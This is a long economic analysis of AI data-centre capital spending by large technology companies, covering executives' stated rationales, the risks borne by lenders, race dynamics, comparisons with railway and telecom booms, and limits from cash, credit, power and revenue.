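The largest companies will spend the money before anyone can answer that question. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than in 2026, and that Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Signed contracts support part of this spending, but executives have also defended it with arguments that go beyond a central forecast, a company's best single estimate of what an investment will earn.

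Spending more than current sales justify can be reasonable for at least four reasons. A small chance of an enormous payoff may outweigh a large chance of a moderate loss. A company may fear that a rival with better AI will take its existing business. Spare capacity may be worth its cost if demand jumps. And managers may believe that very capable AI is close, regardless of this year's sales.

### A small chance of a very large payoff

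In October 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that some people expected superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) within a few years, while others expected it to take five years, seven years or longer. He did not choose between these forecasts, but he wanted to "aggressively front-load building capacity" so that Meta would be ready for "the most optimistic cases" (Meta, *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025).

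A month earlier, Zuckerberg had said that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk (quoted in Lazarus, 2025, *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*). If superintelligence was possible in three years and Meta had planned for five, he said, the company would be badly placed for what he considered the most important technology in history. At the time, $200 billion was nearly three times Meta's yearly capex.

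Zuckerberg also had a fallback if superintelligence took longer. Meta would use the computers to improve its existing apps, and at worst it would slow construction until it needed all the capacity it had built. Gizmodo (2025) asked whether such spending might be overkill if it only "accelerated" Facebook and Instagram. The fallback works better for buildings than for chips. If a chip lasts five years, two idle years use up two-fifths of its useful life.

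### Fear of losing an existing business

In July 2024 an analyst asked Alphabet's Sundar Pichai whether the industry might overbuild the following year. He replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024). He said AI affects all of Alphabet's main products, including Search and YouTube.

That argument is easy to accept for a company that earns most of its money from Search, but it does not establish how much to spend. Alphabet's quarterly capex has almost quadrupled from the $13 billion it spent in the quarter Pichai was discussing, and the argument would justify either amount.

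Amazon faced a similar threat in September 2026, when it blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, from its online store. An assistant that shops on someone's behalf bypasses the advertisements that bring Amazon much of its profit (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*).

Defensive spending can be worth a lot even if it produces no growth. Meta's advertising revenue is about $250 billion a year, and its 2026 capex will cost it about $28 billion a year before electricity and staff. Preventing a lasting 11 percent loss of advertising revenue would roughly cover that cost. Meta had reason to worry, because by the end of 2025 its AI models had fallen behind those of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (Goldman, 2026).

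### The value of having capacity ready

Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, gave the most careful version of this argument in July 2026, on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). She said Meta was trying to get as much capacity as possible for 2026 and 2027. For 2028 and beyond, she said, it was building data centres and networks but leaving decisions about servers until later.

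This lets Meta delay its decision on the racks, the most expensive part. At Bernstein's prices, everything else in a 1 GW data centre costs $12.7 billion, about a third of the total. Keeping that part ready and empty costs about $1.7 billion a year at Epoch AI's yearly rate for buildings. If being ready would earn Meta an extra $5 billion in a shortage, the expense is worthwhile when the chance of a shortage is above about one in three. Meta also avoids buying chips that would age unused.

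On the same call, Zuckerberg said Meta was getting many offers for its computing capacity at "a significant premium over what we paid for it". Rising chip rents make this plausible, but he named no bidders or prices. Meta was considering renting out capacity, so he was partly advertising it.

### Conviction that very capable AI is near

In July 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that superintelligence was coming "sooner rather than later" (Axios, *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat*, 2025). He said Meta was investing "because we have conviction" (Fortune, 2025). He was also recruiting researchers that summer and promised the new team "unparalleled compute", so his audience included people he wanted to hire.

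A year later, he gave better evidence of his conviction by passing up an available profit. He said it would be foolish to sell all of Meta's computing capacity for a short-term gain, because he expected a much higher margin from selling "intelligence" built on it. One of the products he had in mind, a personal assistant that works around the clock, did not exist yet (Fortune, 2026). By then, Meta's free cash flow had fallen 91 percent in a year (Ortutay, 2026).

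Amazon's Andy Jassy also uses the word "conviction", but about returns. His language grew firmer during 2026. In February he denied that the spending was a "quixotic top-line grab", according to CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings*. In April he told shareholders that Amazon would not be conservative, Halverson reported in the Seattle Times. In October he said he saw "a clear line of sight to attractive financial returns", according to Millward (2026) in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*. He called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and added, "We can fund this plan." Fitzgerald, who tracks how often each company mentions superintelligence, found no mentions by Amazon or Alphabet that quarter.

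Jassy also predicted that AWS would become a trillion-dollar business in five to ten years. AWS's revenue is $184 billion a year, and two years of 40 percent growth would raise it to about $360 billion. It would then have to grow by 40 percent a year for three more years to reach $1 trillion within five years, but by only about 14 percent a year for eight more years to reach it within ten.

Some of this was salesmanship. Jassy said that cloud providers' operating margins were about 35 percentage points lower on capacity from neoclouds than on data centres they leased long term, and Microsoft, one of AWS's main rivals, rents from several neoclouds. The call as a whole did not persuade investors, and Amazon's shares fell 7 percent in after-hours trading, D'Innocenzio reported.

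### Why lenders cannot share the bet

Suppose a project costs 100. In the ordinary case it turns out to be worth 70, and in the transformative case 400, with all values in today's money. If p is the chance of the transformative case, the project breaks even when:

70 × (1 − p) + 400 × p = 100

The break-even chance is p = 30/330, or about 9 percent. A company that believes the chance is 15 percent should build, even though it expects to lose money 85 times out of 100.

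A lender who funds the whole project faces the same bad outcome but not the good one. It recovers 70 in the ordinary case and at most 100, including interest, in the transformative case. At a 9 percent chance, the possible arrangements look like this:

| Who takes part | Puts in | Gets in the ordinary case | Gets in the transformative case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner using its own money | 100 | 70 | 400 | 100 |
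| Lender funding everything | 100 | 70 | 100 | 73 |
| Owner who borrows everything | 0 | 0 | 300 | 27 |
| Lender funding 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Shareholders funding the other 30 | 30 | 0 | 330 | 30 |

The lender who funds everything loses 27 on average, and the owner who borrowed the money gains 27. An owner with little of its own money at stake should therefore favour projects with a small chance of a very large payoff. A somewhat higher interest rate would not solve the lender's problem, because to break even it would have to collect all 400 in the transformative case, which would in effect make it the owner.

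A sensible lender would lend 70, because the project is worth at least that much in either case. The lender could lend 100 if a guarantor promised to pay the 30 shortfall in the ordinary case. That promise would cost the guarantor 27 on average, so guarantors want something in return.

Companies can therefore use shareholders' money and existing profits for spending that rests on belief. To borrow for it, they need the investment to earn enough in an ordinary case to repay the debt, or someone else to cover the shortfall.

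### Whether the funding channels follow this rule

Most of them do, if we ask who covers the shortfall when a project turns out to be worth less than it cost:

| Source of money | Who covers the shortfall |
|---|---|
| Operating cash and new shares | Shareholders |
| Ordinary bonds of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft | The company, from its other profits |
| Class A1 and A2 debt on Anthropic's chips | Broadcom |
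| Meta's Louisiana campus | Meta, up to its $28 billion cap |
| CoreWeave's secured chip loans | CoreWeave, while it can pay |
| CoreWeave's ordinary bonds | Bondholders, once the shareholders' money is gone |

Meta is spending on AI because it believes in superintelligence, but its advertising profit protects its bondholders. Its debt rose from $28.8 billion in September 2025 to $83.7 billion in June 2026. Zuckerberg has acknowledged that Meta would survive even if AI disappointed, and contrasted this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on raising more money. Each new bond sale weakens the bondholders' protection a little because it raises Meta's debt relative to its advertising profit.

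CoreWeave's secured lenders advance a smaller share of the equipment cost when the contracts backing the loans are weaker or shorter, so CoreWeave has to fund the riskiest part itself.

CoreWeave's ordinary bonds are the least suitable way to fund a long shot. Their holders have a fixed maximum return and no guarantor, and many bought at yields of around 9 percent. They presumably thought CoreWeave would repay them if its business went roughly as expected, but by October many doubted it. CoreWeave's convertible notes are better suited to a long shot because the lenders share in the gains.

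TeraWulf's Kentucky bonds, which cover about five-sixths of the cost, would break the rule without Google's backstop. Some sovereign wealth funds follow a different rule, because they can accept a low return to advance national aims.

### How a race can leave everyone with too little

Each company may be right to fear its rivals, and the industry may still earn too little to cover its spending. Suppose two invented search companies, Heron and Plover, are each worth 100. Each can spend 50 on AI data centres. If both build, AI creates 60 of new value, which they split equally. If only one builds, it gains 20 of new value and takes 60 from its rival.

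| | Plover builds | Plover does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **Heron builds** | 80 each | Heron 130, Plover 40 |
| **Heron does not build** | Heron 40, Plover 130 | 100 each |

Heron does better by building, whether or not Plover builds. If Plover builds, Heron ends up with 80 instead of 40, and if Plover does not, with 130 instead of 100. Plover faces the same choice, so both build, and each ends up with 80 instead of the 100 it would have had if neither had built.

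Each company can honestly report that its investment paid off. Given that Plover built, Heron was 90 better off, before subtracting the 50 it spent, than if it had not built. But together the two companies spent 100 to create 60 of new value, so adding up each company's own estimate of its return would badly overstate what the industry earned.

In a BBC interview in November 2025, Pichai said that at times "we overshoot collectively as an industry", according to Business Chief's *CEO Sundar Pichai Says No Firm is Safe in AI Market Shakeout*. Quartz reported that he also said no company would be immune if the boom collapsed, "including us". These remarks deserve more weight than most executive statements because they did nothing to help sell Alphabet's shares or services. Gradient Flow argues more bluntly that companies are building because nobody wants to have built too little.

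The outcome of the example depends heavily on how much new value AI creates. If it were 120 instead of 60, each company would end up with 110 and the race would be a good investment. Cloud computing seems closer to that version, because customers want more than AWS and Google Cloud can supply. Search, shopping and social media look more like the original example, since much of the spending there is meant to protect existing advertising revenue or take it from rivals.

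The companies cannot easily stop spending. An agreement among rivals to limit capacity would probably break competition law. Shareholders' objections have had little effect so far. In October 2025 Zuckerberg said, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting", and Meta's shares plunged, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). Meta then roughly doubled its capex. Zuckerberg controls a majority of its votes, so other shareholders cannot overrule him.

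### Railways and telecoms

Zuckerberg has compared the AI boom with the railway and dot-com booms. In both, he said, companies failed after they took on too much debt or demand faded, but they left valuable assets behind.

| Boom | Yearly spending near the peak | What remained useful |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | About 7% of Britain's GDP | Routes, track beds, bridges and tunnels |
| US telecoms, 2000 | About $120 billion, or 1.2% of US GDP | Fibre cables and the ducts that hold them |
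| AI, 2026 (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta) | About $730 billion, equal to about 2.3% of US GDP | Buildings, power connections and, for a few years, chips |

The last percentage is only a rough guide to scale. Some of the $730 billion goes on projects abroad or has nothing to do with AI, while the total leaves out Oracle, the neoclouds and many others. Even so, relative to the economy, the four companies are spending about twice as much as the American telecoms industry did at its peak, and about a third as much as Britain's railways did at theirs.

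British railway investors mostly bought shares. They paid a small deposit and had to pay the rest when the company asked, often after the share price had fallen. By 1850 railway shares had lost more than half their peak value. Most of the loss fell on shareholders, and many of the companies kept building lines and running trains. American railways relied more on bonds, and in the depression of the 1890s companies that ran about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt.

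The telecoms companies of the 1990s also borrowed heavily. WorldCom owed about $41 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in 2002. After Global Crossing failed the same year, a Singaporean company acquired 61.5 percent of the reorganised business for $250 million, a tiny fraction of what its network had cost. New owners of such networks could sell capacity cheaply, which helped make online video affordable a few years later.

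Part of the telecoms boom rested on a bad forecast. Executives and officials repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing about twelvefold a year, when for most of the boom it was roughly doubling each year. Traffic eventually filled much of the fibre, but too late for many of the companies that laid it. AI companies have better evidence of demand, because they can count paying customers and rented chips, but they also have to predict how long demand will keep growing.

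### Whether a boom can benefit society and still ruin investors

Pichai accepts that investors overspent on the early internet, but argues that nobody now doubts the internet was "profound", and he expects the same of AI. Investors lose money in such a boom, but the public keeps the network and pays much less to use it than it cost to build. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told the BBC that AI was real but that some of the investment "will probably be lost".

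The usual reply is that chips age much faster than track or fibre. If the four companies divide their spending as Alphabet does, they are spending about $475 billion of this year's $730 billion on servers and networking equipment that may be nearly worthless by the early 2030s. The other $255 billion or so is for buildings and power equipment, which last longer. Only this longer-lived part, about 0.8 percent of US GDP, is comparable to spending on railways.

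This also weakens Pichai's 2024 reassurance that any excess infrastructure would have a long useful life. On the same call, Alphabet's finance chief said that servers were the largest part of the company's capex.

The reply has limits. Gradient Flow compares AI data centres with both railways and shale drilling, and shale may be the better comparison. A shale well loses most of its output within a few years, and many drilling companies lost money in the 2010s, but American households and factories still got cheap gas. An AI boom could likewise benefit customers while the chips last, and leave behind trained models, better software and power connections. Those benefits would not repay a pension fund that lost money on a data centre. If the public benefits depend on constantly replacing short-lived equipment, they will shrink when investors stop paying for replacements.

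### Telling belief from a forecast

An outsider could start by asking whether a statement can be tested. Jassy's prediction that AWS will grow by more than 40 percent in 2027 and again in 2028 can be, but his trillion-dollar prediction is much harder to test before 2036. Being ready for "the most optimistic cases" is a reason to spend rather than a forecast, so it can't be tested in the same way.

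AWS's backlog of contracts also shows that a large part of Amazon's spending is backed by customer commitments. Meta has no comparable backlog, but its spending might still rest on good private evidence from its advertising business rather than on belief. In July it reported that new AI models had raised conversions on Facebook, such as purchases after people see an ad, by 15.7 percent.

The probability example shows how much depends on this private evidence. Meta needs about 14 percentage points of advertising growth from AI to cover the cost of its 2026 capex. Suppose the transformative case is again worth four times the cost:

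| Advertising growth supplied by AI | Value in the ordinary case, per 100 spent | Chance of the transformative case needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 100 | None |
| 10 points | 71 | 9% |
| 5 points | 36 | 18% |

If AI supplies 14 points, Meta's spending can be justified without any belief in superintelligence. If it supplies five, the spending makes sense only if Zuckerberg thinks there is nearly a one in five chance of an enormous payoff. Investors cannot tell which row applies, and even Meta may not know precisely.

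A company's actions are better evidence of its beliefs than its statements are, but they can also mislead. Meta has chosen to build data centres now and buy the servers later, which looks like a way to keep its options open. But a company certain that superintelligence is coming might do the same, because the servers available in 2028 will be better.

A failed forecast would be better evidence of what drives the spending. If AWS grew by only 20 percent in 2027 and Amazon cut its plans for 2028, the spending probably depended on the forecast. If Amazon instead kept increasing its capex and cited the opportunity of a lifetime, belief would be the better explanation.

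## How far spending can grow

Hyperscalers' capex has grown by about 70 percent a year since 2023. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $730 billion in 2026, which would rise to $6.1 trillion in 2030 if it kept growing at that rate. US GDP in 2026 is about $32.6 trillion, according to an IMF estimate quoted by Software Strategies Blog (2026). World GDP is roughly $125 trillion, and about a quarter of it goes to investment of all kinds, including houses and railways. The table assumes that GDP and world investment grow by 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation.

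| Year | Capex on trend | Compared with US GDP | Compared with world GDP | Compared with world investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | 2% | 0.6% | 2% |
| 2027 | $1.2 trillion | 4% | 0.9% | 4% |
| 2028 | $2.1 trillion | 6% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 2029 | $3.6 trillion | 9% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 2030 | $6.1 trillion | 15% | 4% | 16% |

High inflation would make these shares only slightly smaller. US GDP in current dollars grew at an annual rate of 8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026). If that rate continued, the 2030 figure would still equal 14 percent of US GDP. For four companies to take a sixth of the world's investment, households would have to save much more or other builders would have to give up projects.

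### What companies and analysts expect

None of the four companies has given a figure for 2027. Amazon and Alphabet have promised large increases, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely, which would be growth of about 37 percent.

Analysts' totals differ partly because they include different companies. In September, Goldman Sachs expected five US hyperscalers to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, compared with an average Wall Street forecast of $1.1 trillion (东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元*, 2026). In August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) counted the same five companies plus SpaceX. The research firm TrendForce also counts four Chinese companies. In October, it raised its growth forecast from 50 percent to 60 percent (Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

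Other forecasts are global. In its broadest forecast, Goldman projects that AI investment will reach $1.8 trillion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027*, 2026). In a narrower forecast from 3 December, for AI infrastructure alone, Goldman said capital expenditure could reach $2 trillion in 2028 (东方财富网, *高盛：2028年全球AI基础设施资本支出或达2万亿美元*, 2026).

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | What it counts | 2027 | 2028 |
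|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | July | Hyperscalers | Up 25% | Up 6% |
| S&P | August | Six US companies | Over $1.3 trillion | Slower growth |
| Goldman Sachs | September | Five US companies | $1.2 trillion | |
| TrendForce | October | Nine US and Chinese companies | Over $1.5 trillion | |
| Goldman Sachs | November | All AI investment | $1.8 trillion | |
| Goldman Sachs | December | AI infrastructure worldwide | $1.34 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
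| Bloomberg Intelligence | December | Hyperscalers and neoclouds | Up about 40% | Up 7–9% |

Goldman's economists explained in August why hyperscaler capex is a poor guide to AI investment. It leaves out private and foreign companies, includes spending unrelated to AI, and covers buildings abroad as well as in the United States. They put worldwide AI investment in 2026 at $1.02 trillion, including $581 billion in the United States, according to *8000亿资本开支不是顶？* (卜, 2026).

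The UBS forecast reported in Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* looked unusually cautious in July, but other forecasts have since moved towards it. JPMorgan Private Bank found that three large cloud companies had spent less than expected in the third quarter and that analysts were raising their forecasts by the smallest amount since late 2023 (阿尔法工场, *卖出AI硬件，已成为全球投资者共识*, 2026). On 11 November the investor Stephanie Link said data centre spending by 2030 might be $3–4 trillion rather than the $7 trillion her firm had projected (Thoelcke, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence's latest forecasts include cuts of 11 percent for Microsoft and 2 percent for Amazon (商傳媒, *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成*, 2026).

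The 70 percent trend is close to the forecasts for 2027 but far above most forecasts for later years. In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, the average forecast stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion from 2027 to 2030. In 2030, the average forecast is a fifth of the trend figure.

### What operating cash can pay for

The four companies' operations brought in roughly $700 billion in the year to September 2026. Epoch AI measured growth of 23 percent a year in hyperscalers' operating cash flow. Treating $700 billion as the figure for 2026 gives:

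| Year | Operating cash | Capex on trend | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.86 trillion | $1.24 trillion | $0.38 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.06 trillion | $2.11 trillion | $1.05 trillion |
| 2030 | $1.60 trillion | $6.10 trillion | $4.50 trillion |

The companies also spend this cash on dividends and acquisitions, so the true shortfall would be larger unless new data centres made operating cash grow faster.

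S&P Global Ratings expects all six companies it covers to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. It generally assumes that revenue will grow faster and capex more slowly in 2028. The average forecast is consistent with a recovery in 2029, when capex of $1.1 trillion would be less than the companies' $1.3 trillion of operating cash.

### What lenders can absorb

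Goldman expects hyperscalers to borrow $420 billion in 2027. Added to $860 billion of operating cash, that would just cover the year's spending if it follows the trend. The same amount of borrowing would fall far short in 2028, when spending on trend would require over $1 trillion of outside money.

The Bank of England's figures imply that investment-grade companies sell about $3.8 trillion of bonds a year, since $305 billion is 8 percent of the total. If the four companies borrowed $1.05 trillion in 2028, that would equal more than a quarter of today's annual sales. Some bond funds and insurers had already reached their limits by the autumn. Private credit and sovereign wealth funds could supply some of the money, but neoclouds and data centre developers want it too.

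The amount lenders supply also changes quickly. Worldwide AI debt sales fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh. Neither month was typical, but a year at June's pace would raise almost $1.4 trillion, and a year at September's pace less than $0.3 trillion.

As a rough guess, lenders and new shareholders can keep supplying half as much as the companies' operating cash, about the share Goldman's forecast implies for 2027. That would allow total capex of about $1.3 trillion in 2027, $1.6 trillion in 2028 and $2.4 trillion in 2030. If all the outside money were debt, the companies would add $2.4 trillion of debt over four years. Interest at 6 percent would cost $145 billion a year, or 9 percent of their operating cash in 2030. They could afford that, so lenders' limits on exposure to a few borrowers would probably constrain spending before interest costs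 did.

### What revenue can justify

Suppose AI brings in $500 billion a year, and half of that is left for capital costs after electricity, staff and other expenses. If revenue never grew, it would support steady capex of $250 billion a year. (Investors would take some of that as their return, which this example ignores.)

Companies don't buy equipment only for today's customers, however. If they have to buy capacity two years ahead, what matters is the revenue they expect by then:

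| Expected growth per year | Revenue in two years | Capex it supports now |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $1,445 billion | About $720 billion |
| 20% | $720 billion | $360 billion |
| None | $500 billion | $250 billion |

This is why spending can fall while revenue is still rising. Suppose companies spend $720 billion this year because they expect revenue to grow by 70 percent. Revenue then grows by only 20 percent, to $600 billion, and they expect that rate to continue. Their revenue now supports $432 billion of capex, 40 percent less than before, even though revenue has risen by $100 billion. Even if revenue did grow by 70 percent, to $850 billion, capex would fall by 15 percent if companies then expected growth of 20 percent. Economists call this dependence of investment on sales growth the accelerator.

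Real companies could not cut their spending so neatly. They can postpone chips more easily than buildings, and take-or-pay contracts would slow the cuts.

By this rule, $730 billion of capex in 2026 requires about $1.46 trillion of AI revenue in 2028. Outsiders can identify about $170 billion a year, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft's AI business, and this would have to almost triple in each of the next two years. Some of the capex serves ordinary cloud customers and advertising, and hyperscalers were already spending more than $150 billion a year before the boom. Even after subtracting that $150 billion, AI revenue would have to grow about 2.6-fold each year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew fivefold in the past year, so this is possible, but it leaves little room for growth to slow.

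Published estimates seem to conflict because they measure different things. Goldman said in September that hyperscalers would need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even on their 2027 spending. The payback formula gives nearly the same result, about $295 billion a year for $1.2 trillion of data centres. But that revenue would cover only one year's purchases. If the companies spent as much again in 2028, they would need another $300 billion a year.

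Bain now estimates that yearly spending could reach $1.5 trillion by 2031, which would require more than $6 trillion of AI revenue a year (Cooter, 2026, *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*). The same article reports Gartner's view that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 but will get at most $3.6 trillion. Part of that gap may come from equipment that companies buy late in the period, which will still be earning revenue in the 2030s. Even so, revenue would have to be more than twice Gartner's forecast to close the gap.

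### Power, chips and permits

Goldman forecast in December that builders would add about 20 GW of AI data centres worldwide in 2026, 35 GW in 2027 and 57 GW in 2028. It considers only about 35 GW of the 2028 total relatively low-risk, and most of the rest depends on projects that have not broken ground. At the forecast's cost of about $35 billion per gigawatt, the lower-risk 35 GW would cost $1.2 trillion and the full 57 GW would cost $2.0 trillion. If the 70 percent trend continued, four companies alone would spend $2.1 trillion in 2028.

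Gartner (2026) is less optimistic about power. It expects all data centres to use 565 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026 and more than 1,200 in 2030, and warns that grids will not be able to supply all the sites that builders want. The increase equals about 72 GW of continuous power. If data centres use 80 percent of their capacity on average, builders would have to add about 23 GW a year, at a cost of about $900 billion a year if each gigawatt costs $40 billion. The $6.1 trillion on the trend line for 2030 would buy about 150 GW in that year alone, which is more than the average power that all the world's data centres would draw that year in Gartner's forecast.

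Power limits capacity more strictly than it limits spending. An owner can put new chips in an old building without a new grid connection. If the world had 100 GW of AI data centres and their owners replaced the racks every five years, they would spend about $540 billion a year on racks at Bernstein's prices without adding any power. Builders can also avoid the grid with gas turbines or fuel cells, at a higher cost.

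A chip shortage can even raise spending for a while. New chip factories take years to build, so when demand jumps, manufacturers can charge more for the chips and memory they already make. Spending then rises faster than the amount of computing it buys.

In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast for spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion. It blamed slower growth in AI developers' new revenue, tighter financing and delays to 5.8 GW of American data centres (EconoTimes, *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion*, 2026). At $40 billion per gigawatt, those delays postpone about $230 billion of investment. If chips make up half to two-thirds of the cost of a data centre, spending $923 billion on chips implies total spending of $1.4–1.8 trillion. Dell'Oro Group, another research firm, expects spending on all data centres to reach $1.7 trillion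 by 2030 (Quinn, *Hyperscalers Push Global Data Centre Capex Toward $1.7 Trillion*).

The chief executive of Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, lists permitting and skilled labour alongside power as the limits on construction. Bloomberg Intelligence's cuts for Microsoft and Amazon partly reflect a push for tighter control of data centres after the November elections. A company can pay more for turbines or electricians, but if a county bans data centres, the company has to start again elsewhere.

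A lack of customer demand is not yet limiting spending. Thoelcke reports that Oracle had 97.9 percent of its GPUs in use and was renewing expiring contracts at 20 percent higher prices.

### If AI can do most paid work

These limits would be much higher if AI could do a large share of the work that people are now paid for. Workers earn about half of the world's output, or somewhat more than $60 trillion a year. If AI suppliers charged half of what the same work costs today, and spent half of their revenue on capital, the results would be:

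| Share of paid work done by AI | AI revenue per year | Capex it supports per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.6 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| 20% | $6.2 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| 40% | $12.5 trillion | $6.2 trillion |

The trend figure for 2030 would make economic sense if AI were about to do two-fifths of the world's paid work. The weak point in this reasoning is the price AI companies could charge. If several companies can supply an AI accountant, competition will push the price towards the cost of running it, which could be far below half an accountant's salary. Customers would then get most of the benefit, and AI companies would have much less revenue to spend on data centres. But lower prices might also lead people to buy far more accounting, or work that nobody can afford today.

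Epoch AI's GATE (2025) is a mathematical model of an economy in which AI gradually takes over work. It runs as a loop:

1. Investment buys computing and pays for research into better chips and software.
2. As developers train AI with more computing, and use it more efficiently, AI becomes able to do more of the economy's tasks.
3. Computers do those tasks alongside people, so the economy produces more.
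4. The extra output pays for more investment.

In one economic model, a planner chooses how much to invest each year to make people as well off as possible over the long run. With the model's default settings, the planner would have invested roughly $25 trillion in AI in 2025. That is about a fifth of world output and about 60 times hyperscalers' capex that year, which was $416 billion.

If AI would eventually double world output, getting there a year earlier would be worth about $125 trillion, so spending $25 trillion to do so would be well worth it. The result also reflects the model's assumption that the number of AI workers can grow as fast as factories can make chips.

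GATE assumes that the planner knows how much computing it will take to automate each share of the work, while real investors could spend $25 trillion and find that they needed a hundred times more, or that more computing was not enough. The planner also counts everyone's gains, but Amazon can repay its lenders only from what its customers pay. The model includes a cost for expanding very quickly, but it leaves out refused permits and ten-year waits for a grid connection. Some work may also stay with people because it is physical, because customers prefer a human, or because the law requires one. Epoch AI presents GATE as a way to explore assumptions, not as a forecast. Its result should not be taken as a spending target, but it shows that modest limits on spending depend on AI doing only a modest share of all work.

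Many economists expect that share to be small. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks in the American economy, and that companies would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks, within ten years. With average cost savings of about 14 percent on each, productivity would rise by about 0.7 percent over the decade. Goldman's economists had estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise world output by 7 percent over ten years.

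Acemoglu's evidence came from early AI assistants, and today's models can do much more. If companies automated the full 20 percent of tasks and saved twice as much on each, his method would give a gain of nearly 6 percent, close to Goldman's figure. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in their assumptions about how much companies will use AI and how much it will save them.

Suppose AI suppliers earn $1 for every $2 that their customers gain. A gain of 0.7 percent across the world economy would then give suppliers about $440 billion of revenue a year, enough for steady capex of only $220 billion. A gain of 6 percent would give them $3.75 trillion and support $1.9 trillion of capex.

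Two years into Acemoglu's decade, AI revenue of $170 billion a year is more than a third of the lower revenue figure. That suggests his estimate is too low, unless many customers are paying for tools that will not repay their cost. There is no sign yet of the growth GATE describes. US GDP grew at an annual rate of only 1.5 percent after inflation in the second quarter of 2026, though one quarter is weak evidence about a change that could take many years.

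### Which limit comes first

How far spending can grow depends on how fast AI revenue grows from its current $170 billion a year. The table uses the same rule as the $500 billion example, in which companies buy two years ahead and half of revenue pays for capital.

| Growth of AI revenue per year | Capex it supports in 2027 | Capex it supports in 2028 | First limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.3 trillion | $0.4 trillion | Revenue |
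| 100% | $0.7 trillion | $1.4 trillion | Revenue in 2027, then possibly power |
| 200% | $2.3 trillion | $6.9 trillion | Power and chips |

**At 50 percent growth**, revenue would justify only about $440 billion of capex in 2027, including $150 billion for the ordinary business of Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. That is 40 percent less than the four companies are spending now. Neoclouds would have to stop building first, because their lenders rely on AI revenue. The four companies could keep building for a while out of other profits if their managers still believed in a much larger payoff. Without new borrowing, their operating cash would limit their capex to about $860 billion in 2027.

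Even if revenue doubles every year, it will not justify the $1.1 trillion of spending that analysts expect in 2027. In 2028, revenue would support up to about $1.4 trillion, cash and borrowing about $1.6 trillion, and the safer part of Goldman's construction forecast about $1.2 trillion. The average forecast of $1.2 trillion for that year is therefore reasonable, though it depends on revenue doubling twice.

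If revenue grew 200 percent, it would justify far more data centres in 2027 than anyone could build. Computing capacity would stay scarce and rental prices high, which would bring in cash and reassure lenders. The supply of power and chips would then limit how fast spending could grow. Something like this happened to the hyperscalers in the first half of 2026.

Capex also has the furthest to fall when revenue is growing fast. If revenue tripled to $510 billion in 2027, it would support $2.3 trillion of capex as long as companies expected it to keep tripling. If they came to expect 50 percent growth instead, the same revenue would support less than $0.6 trillion.
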